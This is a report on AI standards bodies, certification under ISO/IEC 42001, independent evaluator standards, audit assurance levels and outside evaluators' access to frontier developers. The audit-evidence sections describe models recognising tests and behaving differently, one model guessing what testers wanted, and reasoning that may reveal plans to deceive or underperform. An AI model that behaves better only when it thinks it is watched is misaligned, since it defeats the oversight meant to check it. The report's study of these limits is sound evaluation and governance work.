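ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi based on interviews with 50 standards experts, counts 45 participating countries and 25 observers. By July 2026 the subcommittee had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority.

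A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. The subcommittee takes it up if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least five promise to supply experts. Those experts form a working group and write a draft, and the whole committee then comments on it. The aim is consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so a single country can't block a text.

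National bodies then vote for twelve weeks on a Draft International Standard. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then needs technical changes, the members vote again for eight weeks on the final version. ISO and IEC then publish the standard, which they normally charge for, and review it at least every five years.

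Roberts and Ziosi say that developing a standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months from start to finish. A 36-month project that began when Anthropic published its first safety framework, in September 2023, would have ended in September 2026, by which time the framework had reached version 3.4. An outside organisation can shorten the process by submitting a specification it has already written, and a fast-track procedure skips some of the early stages. Roberts and Ziosi consider both routes still slow compared with the pace of AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted.

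The experts in a working group represent their countries, but many of them work for large technology companies. Some interviewees said these companies place staff on several national committees at once, which multiplies their influence because each country has one vote. One interviewee said Big Tech pays people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Members from the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain.

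Several frontier developers, including OpenAI, are largely absent from the standards committees. They have no tradition of attending and little commercial reason to start. Makers of internet equipment needed common standards for their products to work together, but a language model works without them. Companies have plenty of influence on the committees, but little of it comes from those that know frontier models best.

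### What a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is one of the few international AI standards that companies have begun to use. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must decide which activities the system covers, and its top management must adopt an AI policy. The organisation must also assess the risks of its AI, choose how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. Other clauses cover staff competence, records, internal audits and the correction of faults. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and incident reporting, and a company may leave one out if it explains why.

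The standard requires a company to have a process for assessing risk, but it doesn't set how safe a model must be. The company's own management decides how much risk is acceptable. If a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help, a certifier would check that the developer has a procedure for assessing that risk, that someone is responsible for the procedure and that staff follow it, but would not run the hacking tests. In principle, a company could accept a large risk, document the decision properly and keep its certificate.

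There are still good reasons to certify the process. Some of the Oxford interviewees thought certifying the organisation might be better, because a certificate for a particular model, like an audit finding, could soon be out of date. A company that has to record its decisions also leaves evidence for later auditors. Problems arise when customers or journalists mistake the certificate for a finding about the model.

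Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which the company announced in January 2025, shows how the chain of checks works. Schellman, an American audit firm accredited for this work by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), issued the certificate. A certifier normally reviews the documents first, then checks whether practice matches them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

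ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, for example on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate before then, when no published international rule specifically covered the competence of AI management auditors. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB can now use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide whether a certifier is qualified.

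Even when every part of this chain works properly, nobody in it examines Claude. ANAB examines Schellman's competence and impartiality, and Schellman examines Anthropic's management system.

### Europe's late standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards on ten subjects in the AI Act, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which also considers whether Europe can adopt standards from ISO and IEC. In some areas, Europe could not adopt them. For example, JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for quality management because ISO/IEC 42001 is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

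Because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the Act, a regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption begins only after that reference is published. Companies may also prove compliance without following the standard, but this is usually harder.

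CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted an emergency measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, when everyone may still comment, the committee can skip the formal vote and publish. It then deals with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but it means publishing standards before known objections have been answered.

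The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, and the standard was published by August. It covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life and supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage quality.

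EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), an announcement by the Estonian standards body, calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the June catalogue entry still listed it as "Not Harmonized". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October, but neither date creates the presumption.

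Most of the other standards that companies are waiting for were still drafts in July 2026. By then JTC 21 had published 18 documents, many of them reports and guidance, and had 35 in development, including the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. Much of the rest depends on CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went to national members for enquiry in May 2026, more than a year after the original deadline for the whole set.

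The committee's membership is also in dispute. A complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21, then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. These questions are fair because the committee is private and its text can decide, in practice, what a law requires.

The larger gap for frontier developers is that no harmonised standards cover the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. JTC 21's standards concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice takes the place of harmonised standards.

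### American guidance and the international network

NIST can publish faster because it does not need the votes of 45 countries. Its AI Risk Management Framework appeared in January 2023. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) describes the framework's four functions: "Govern" covers top-level policy and an organisation's culture, "Map" puts risks and benefits in context, "Measure" assesses the risks, and "Manage" acts on them. On paper, the framework is demanding for a voluntary one. Under "Measure", for example, an organisation should record the risks it has decided not to measure and give its reasons. But the framework has no pass mark, and companies can ignore this advice without breaking any rule.

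NIST has also tried to speed up the formal standards bodies. Under its "zero drafts" project, NIST writes a preliminary text, collects public comments and then offers the result to a standards committee as a starting point. This lets people comment who could never afford to sit on the committee. But some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that they would still lack meaningful influence without full participation.

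In 2025 NIST published an outline of a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended the developers' own technical reports as material for the draft, especially those on capability assessments and third-party assessments. The Forum's reports contain practical knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. They also give the companies a way to shape an international standard without spending years on a committee.

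In January 2026, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, then released a more specific document, a draft called AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmark tests of language models. Evaluators outside the United States are also using it as a reference. It appears in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written in July for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

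Members of the network have also published their own advice, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has summarised. Canada's institute wants evaluators to state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or let developers train on the questions. The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time or computing power to start by asking which results would affect a decision. The advice is useful but too general for a certifier to check whether evaluators followed it.

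### The case for leaving the frontier to others

Roberts and Ziosi wanted to know whether traditional standards bodies should try to govern the newest AI. They chose a varied group of 50 interviewees, including people from rival organisations and from the companies and governments that use standards. This was sensible, since people who write standards for a living have an interest in more of them. The interviews focused on unfair bias in large language models, which the researchers do not present as representative of all other problems.

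The interviewees thought well of the traditional bodies. Governments and companies trust them, their procedures are robust, many countries take part, and their earlier standards have had real effects. One weakness they saw was that few companies use the international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish so many documents that serve a similar purpose. Interviewees said they felt overwhelmed by the choice.

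Standards committees are also used to settling technical disagreements, but disagreements about fairness are partly moral and legal. In American practice, it is a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most favoured group. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Participation was also unequal, and attempts to fix this slowed the work further, because new members often joined partway through and reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

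Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should work on "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice has settled, and partner with industry groups and government institutes, which would handle "leading-edge" technical detail. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities and document the method. An institute would supply the current tests and replace them as models improved, without anyone having to revise the standard.

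Roberts and Ziosi considered two other solutions. One was to let newer organisations replace the old ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force replaced ISO in setting internet standards when ISO's own were not widely adopted. But internet companies needed common standards to connect their networks. Safety standards mainly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write strict ones unless somebody presses them. The other solution was for ISO to use its fast procedures more often. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this would weaken the consensus that gives ISO its authority and still leave it slower than its rivals.

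Others argue that frontier testing is too important to wait until practice settles. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that the EU was already requiring evaluations of general-purpose models when no standard existed for the quality of those evaluations. They proposed a dedicated taskforce within the bodies that the AI Act created. Such a taskforce could move faster than ISO and, unlike an industry group, would belong to a public authority. The field changes every few months, so if standards bodies wait for practice to settle, a standard may arrive after developers have released the models that made it necessary.

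The developers' position is closer to Roberts and Ziosi's. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) favours improving best practice now, alongside slower work on formal standards. It accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims and contribute methods and expertise, but it recommends these assessments "where appropriate", as judged by the developer.

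Roberts and Ziosi are persuasive about speed, and events in Europe fit their argument, since the first of JTC 21's main standards to appear was on quality management, an old and well-understood subject. Their evidence on values applies less well to frontier AI, because people disagree much more about what is fair than about whether a model should help someone make a pathogen. The weakest part of their proposal is its choice of who writes the leading-edge rules. Some of the industry groups it would rely on are made up of the companies the rules are meant to restrain, which is the same problem Roberts and Ziosi raise when they reject the internet model.

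### Evaluators write their own standard

Evaluators could also write those rules, since they know the current methods and have no model to sell. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, has published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is about 19 pages long, including a checklist that the evaluator completes for each piece of work.

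AEF-1 sets out the conditions under which an evaluator should work, but does not prescribe which tests to use. The evaluator should have enough access, time and other resources to reach a sound conclusion, which the standard suggests often takes at least 20 business days. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. The evaluator also chooses the methods and analysis, describes both openly, and protects sensitive information.

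SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies these rules. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters so it can see what the model could do if somebody bypassed them. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result. Developers may read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they have no right to remove an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

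Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a set of test questions that it shares with nobody and compares a model's score on them with the model's score on the shared questions. A much better score on the shared questions could mean that the model saw them in training.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists the evaluators Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. The standard places no duty on developers, although only they can grant the access and time it calls for.

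NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, a quarter of the time that AEF-1 suggests. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four days. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but because of it, SecureBio publicly recorded the shortfall, so readers can discount the results accordingly.

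Evaluators have also joined other experts in writing rules for developers' reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including what each test measures, how the company ran it and how the result affected its decisions. The group included staff of METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford. Outsiders can at least use such a list to tell when a report omits something important.

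*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1 in detail. His strongest criticism is that the checklist's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses anyone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Many scientific journals also ask about earlier ties, and PNAS, a leading American journal, asks about the previous 48 months.

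Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the assessor, but doesn't bar a rival developer from doing so. It would only require disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named in November as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, though he acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

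These are serious gaps, though he probably goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and his evidence about the job talks comes from METR's own published disclosures. The general duty covered the talks even though the specific question did not, but their disclosure depended on METR's candour, because the evaluator fills in the checklist and nobody certifies the answers.

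The Forum could close the gap on recent and future employers by adding a line or two to its checklist, which would not need the national votes required to change an ISO standard. But its members would have to agree to stricter rules for themselves, and many of the qualified people in this small field have worked for a developer or may want to.

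## What does an audit of a frontier developer examine, and how sure can it be?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside criteria as well as verify a developer's claims, because those claims may be too weak to be worth checking. In their example, a developer says only that it thought about safety before releasing a system. An auditor could confirm that claim and still learn almost nothing about the risk.

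### Four kinds of risk

The proposal covers four categories of risk that an auditor can link to something a developer did or failed to do. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud. Unintended behaviour includes actions that neither the developer nor users wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files, and loss of human control. Information security risks include theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of the models. Emergent social phenomena include emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm.

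Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system, such as self-driving car crashes, and those that did little harm, such as made-up citations in a textbook. The check is reasonable, but a database of past incidents can't show whether the list covers harms that nobody has seen yet. The list also omits slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

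Existing rules are narrower. When Brundage and colleagues compared them in January 2026, the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI left out the social category, and the EU's Code of Practice covered it only in part. An auditor who used only the criteria in the American statutes would have no reason to check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in September that the industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues consider a wider range of risks, but they mention biased outputs only as one example of unintended behaviour, and only where the harm could be large.

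### Why the auditor looks at the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may examine the wrong system. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the flagship model is therefore weak evidence about the others.

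The same model becomes more dangerous if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so the results of testing one configuration may not apply to the one customers use.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still supply the pieces over several others, or carry out the task inside a program that chains many small steps.

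Finally, a company that protects its product well may still have poor security in its laboratory. A thief who copies the model weights can run the model without any of the filters that an auditor tested. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft.

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine computing hardware and governance as well as the models. Hardware records help to show what a company has been doing, since even an undisclosed large training run would have used many chips. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less weight if its writer needed a favourable result to meet a launch date, and interviews with staff may reveal this when the report does not.

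This argument for auditing the whole company is persuasive, but such an audit takes more people, time and money than a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only part of a company, as long as the auditor explains how that part relates to the whole.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose again that a developer claims its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help.

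The auditor and the developer first agree on a contract that sets out the audit's scope, its aims and each side's duties. They must decide, for example, whether the audit covers only the public version of a model or also a version with fewer restrictions for selected customers. The auditor should be free to widen the scope if something worrying turns up, because a company can technically keep its promises under a narrow scope while serious risks go unexamined.

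The auditor next needs criteria for how much evidence is enough. These can come from laws, standards, industry practice and the developer's own safety framework, with experts filling the gaps. In January 2026, no generally accepted set of criteria was detailed enough for frontier AI. California's governor later asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Until there is an accepted set, an auditor can at least write down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as scientists do when they register a study in advance. This stops the auditor or the developer from changing the pass marks afterwards.

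To check the cyberattack claim, the auditor then needs enough access to use the model heavily through its programming interface and to test a version without safety training or filters. The auditor also needs to read incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, the auditor might work on the company's premises or on a monitored computer that the company supplies. The developer should not be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare its next model for them. The access developers have granted in practice varies from contract to contract and usually falls well short of this.

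The auditor runs private tests of the model's hacking ability and repeats some of the developer's own tests. Specialists try to break through the safeguards, as a determined attacker would. The auditor also compares the release checklist with what staff say happened, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers receive. The developer should promise not to train on the test questions. The auditor can plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it, which would suggest that the developer broke the promise.

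The developer sees the draft findings and may correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the conclusions. It might show, for example, that one failed test used an outdated filter. But it should not be able to negotiate the verdict. It may be hard to separate correcting a fact from softening a judgement, so Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the developer's objections and the replies to them. An arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes.

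Companies may also fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but a clean report could then mean either that the auditor found nothing wrong or that it found a serious fault and the company repaired it.

The final report gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. It also lists what the auditor left out and why, including any access the developer refused. If the developer refused without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as established practice in financial auditing allows. The board and senior executives receive the full text, and the public may get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

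A finding should expire when the conditions behind it change. The report on the cyberattack claim would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If the developer then gave the model a new hacking tool, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had looked again. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would watch the live settings continuously. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to cancel a finding. The methods are also changing more slowly than the systems they measure, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

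### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can distinguish, for example, an auditor's report of no serious problem after three weeks of testing from the same report after three years inside the company.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system through a programming interface; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of this system revealed no glaring problem |
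| 2. Moderate | A partial view of how key models work inside; samples of logs; full safety cases; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Several months or more | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules for this model |
| 3. High | All models and their weights, training data, any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
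| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly unknown way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Continuous | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would cheat given the chance |

The assurance level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, favorable or not. An auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a company advertises a level 3 audit without giving the result, readers therefore can't tell from the level whether the company is safe.

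The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, where auditors stop assuming good faith. Below level 3, they can find mistakes, sloppy work and gaps between policy and practice, but are unlikely to uncover deliberate fraud. At level 3, they should detect most concealment. Level 4 borrows from arms control, where each side must plan for the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 may eventually be necessary for an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

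They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. An audit at either of the two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

In January 2026 the best practice Brundage and colleagues knew of was at level 1. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. Some professions would not call such a limited review an audit, but Brundage and colleagues do because it adds something to the company's own claims. They expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection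 for trade secrets.

### Why the higher levels are not ready

Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

The first obstacle is that an auditor can rule out deception only by knowing that the company has held nothing back. This is hard because very small actions can have large consequences. One employee could switch off a safety feature or carry the model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could compare the computing power a company owns with the power used in its declared training runs, and treat any large gap as a warning. They could also offer rewards to whistleblowers. But comparing computing power would do little to catch the employee with the USB stick, and rewards work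 only if someone other than the culprit knows what happened.

Secrecy is another problem, because the information most likely to convince a sceptic is often the information that would most help a competitor or a criminal. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they need too much computation for practical use at scale. Another method runs tests inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so that the developer cannot see the questions and the tester cannot copy the model. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

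To keep assurance high, auditors also have to notice important changes soon after they happen. A simple solution is to place auditors inside the company, as American regulators already do with their staff at large banks and nuclear plants. Anthropic and OpenAI followed the same idea in September 2026 when they promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This access brings an audit closer to level 3 but not all the way, because level 3 also requires that auditors have the authority to examine any area of concern and that someone other than the audited company pays them.

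### What limits the evidence

Even with generous access, an auditor has to infer how a system will behave in the world from a limited set of tests. Many tests measure something narrower than their names suggest. A model might solve hacking puzzles that resemble its training data but fail against a real network. It might also fail the puzzles and still be useful to a criminal with good tools and weeks to spend. Tests also tend to examine single uses of a system, while serious harm may build up over many uses. Someone with more skill or patience than the testers may also find worse behaviour than they did.

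A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Frontier models can often recognise tests, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how reliably models do so and how easy each test is to spot. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such counts give only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

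It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that controlled simulated robots, found no systematic effect on outcomes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others, but this correlation could also arise because the episodes that look most like tests differ in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid and did so.

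Experiments that alter a model's reasoning have given mixed results on whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. An auditor therefore cannot assume that good behaviour in a test is fake, or that it is genuine.

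*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. As a possible remedy, the paper describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor can try this only with access to the model's internal workings, which level 1 does not usually include.

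Brundage and colleagues think that limited time and resources may be the most important constraint on audits. To find out what a model can do at its best, testers have to experiment with instructions, tools and sometimes extra training. Assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often take only days. SecureBio, for example, had four days with GPT-6 Astra. Technical problems use up some of that time. Developers limit how many questions an evaluator may send per minute, update a model halfway through a test, or substitute a weaker version without warning when their servers are busy. If a model fails a hacking test, the auditor may not know whether it lacks the skill or the testers ran out of time to draw it out.

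An auditor at the lower levels also depends on documents that the developer selects. The company can mislead the auditor without lying, for example by handing over three careful safety reviews and leaving out a rushed fourth, perhaps only because nobody wrote it up properly. At level 2 the auditor can repeat some of the company's tests and compare its records with what staff say, which makes selective reporting harder. But the auditor can still miss problems in whatever it did not sample.

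### How much a clean sample proves

This example uses invented numbers. An auditor wants to know how often a model gives serious help with cyberattacks. The auditor draws 10,000 of the model's 100 million conversations at random. Reviewers read all 10,000 and find no such help.

An auditor who draws 10,000 conversations at random and finds no incidents can report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate of incidents is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were p, the chance of drawing 10,000 clean conversations would be (1 − p) to the power of 10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three, because after n clean results it is roughly 3 divided by n.

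If 100 million conversations have an incident rate of up to 3 in 10,000, they could include from zero to about 30,000 incidents. The auditor can't tell from the sample which end of that range is closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they catch only half, the chance of finding an incident in any one conversation is p ÷ 2, and the bound doubles to about 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 incidents. Reviewers could realistically miss incidents, since an attacker may split a request into harmless-looking pieces.

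A larger sample lowers the limit, but slowly. To lower it from 30,000 incidents to 30, the auditor would have to check about 10 million conversations, even with perfect reviewers. Software could do most of the reading, but the auditor would then need to know how many incidents it misses. The limit also covers only the conversations that the auditor could have drawn. If the developer leaves out its own staff's use of the model, even a very large sample gives no information about that use.

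Random sampling can show that a problem is uncommon, but it can't reliably rule out a rare disaster. To check for those, an auditor does better to search where trouble is likely, such as among accounts that the filters have already flagged, and to have specialists attack the safeguards directly. Such a search can find more incidents, but it doesn't give a simple estimate of how often they occur.

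### Box-ticking and false comfort

A common objection to audits is that companies learn to pass them without becoming safer. If an auditor checks whether a developer has a team that attacks its own models, the developer can set up a small one and give it little to do. When people must meet a measured target, they work on the measurement and neglect its purpose, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Financial auditing has struggled with this for decades, and inspectors of American audit firms have repeatedly complained of box-ticking procedures that may miss larger problems.

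Audits can also reassure people more than they should. Investors often believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable confidence that the accounts contain no serious misstatement. The misunderstanding could be worse with frontier AI, because few readers can judge the tests for themselves. A customer who hears that outsiders have audited a model may relax useful precautions.

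Brundage and colleagues propose ways to guard against both box-ticking and false comfort. To avoid box-ticking, they would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change with the technology. Auditors would use professional judgement and look for unexpected failures, as security testers do when they break into a client's network with permission. Besides their proposed "auditor of auditors", they suggest publishing measures of audit quality, such as whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. To avoid false comfort, they would print the assurance level, the assumptions and the conditions for expiry on every report.

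Relying on judgement is a good answer to box-ticking, but the more an audit depends on it, the easier it is for a lenient auditor to defend a lenient verdict, and for a company to look for one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and it is why their plan needs a strong supervisor.

Assurance levels are a weaker answer to the concern that audits give false comfort. They help a regulator or insurer who knows what the levels mean, but a company can still announce that independent experts have audited its model and mention the level only in a footnote. The levels would work better if buyers and lawmakers asked for a specific one, as Brundage and colleagues propose for government purchasing in health and defence.

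Miranda Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology and formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, objected in remarks reported by Broadband Breakfast that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An auditor may correctly find that the cyberattack claim is false and recommend a delay, and the developer may still release the model. Brundage and colleagues largely agree with Bogen, since they describe auditing as a complement to regulation and say companies need strong incentives to meet the standards. Without those incentives, a company could ignore even the more reliable findings of a level 4 audit.

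## What access have outside evaluators been given?

Outside evaluators have gradually gained more access to frontier developers, though their freedom to publish has grown more slowly. At first they mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. From late 2025, the evaluator METR also read unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports, and in early 2026 it tested the most capable internal models of four companies. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic.

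### Short tests before release

Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how some organisations run their own tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking or planning laboratory work, while others review the company's methods. Reviewing methods makes sense when an experiment needs more computing power than an outsider has. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It changed the procedure in response to reviewers' comments. OpenAI also asks specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a model and score how useful its guidance is.

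Some of these testers had more access than a customer would. For GPT-5, those working on cyberattacks and biological risks received versions with and without safety measures. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which may reveal a plan to deceive a tester or to do badly on purpose.

Outside evaluators often had little time to test models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers about safety, that it had given testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates. But METR, one of those testers, complained in April 2025 that it had relatively little time with the model.

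OpenAI also required testers to get written approval before publishing their work, according to contract excerpts it released in November 2025. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models and their own terms as confidential, so testers also needed permission to disclose those terms.

OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect confidential information and check facts. The cuts could be minor. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers could not verify this, but he was free to say what kind of material was missing.

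Even with plenty of time and no redactions, a test of the finished model comes too late for some dangers. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before anyone outside can buy it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the July incident supports the argument.

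### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

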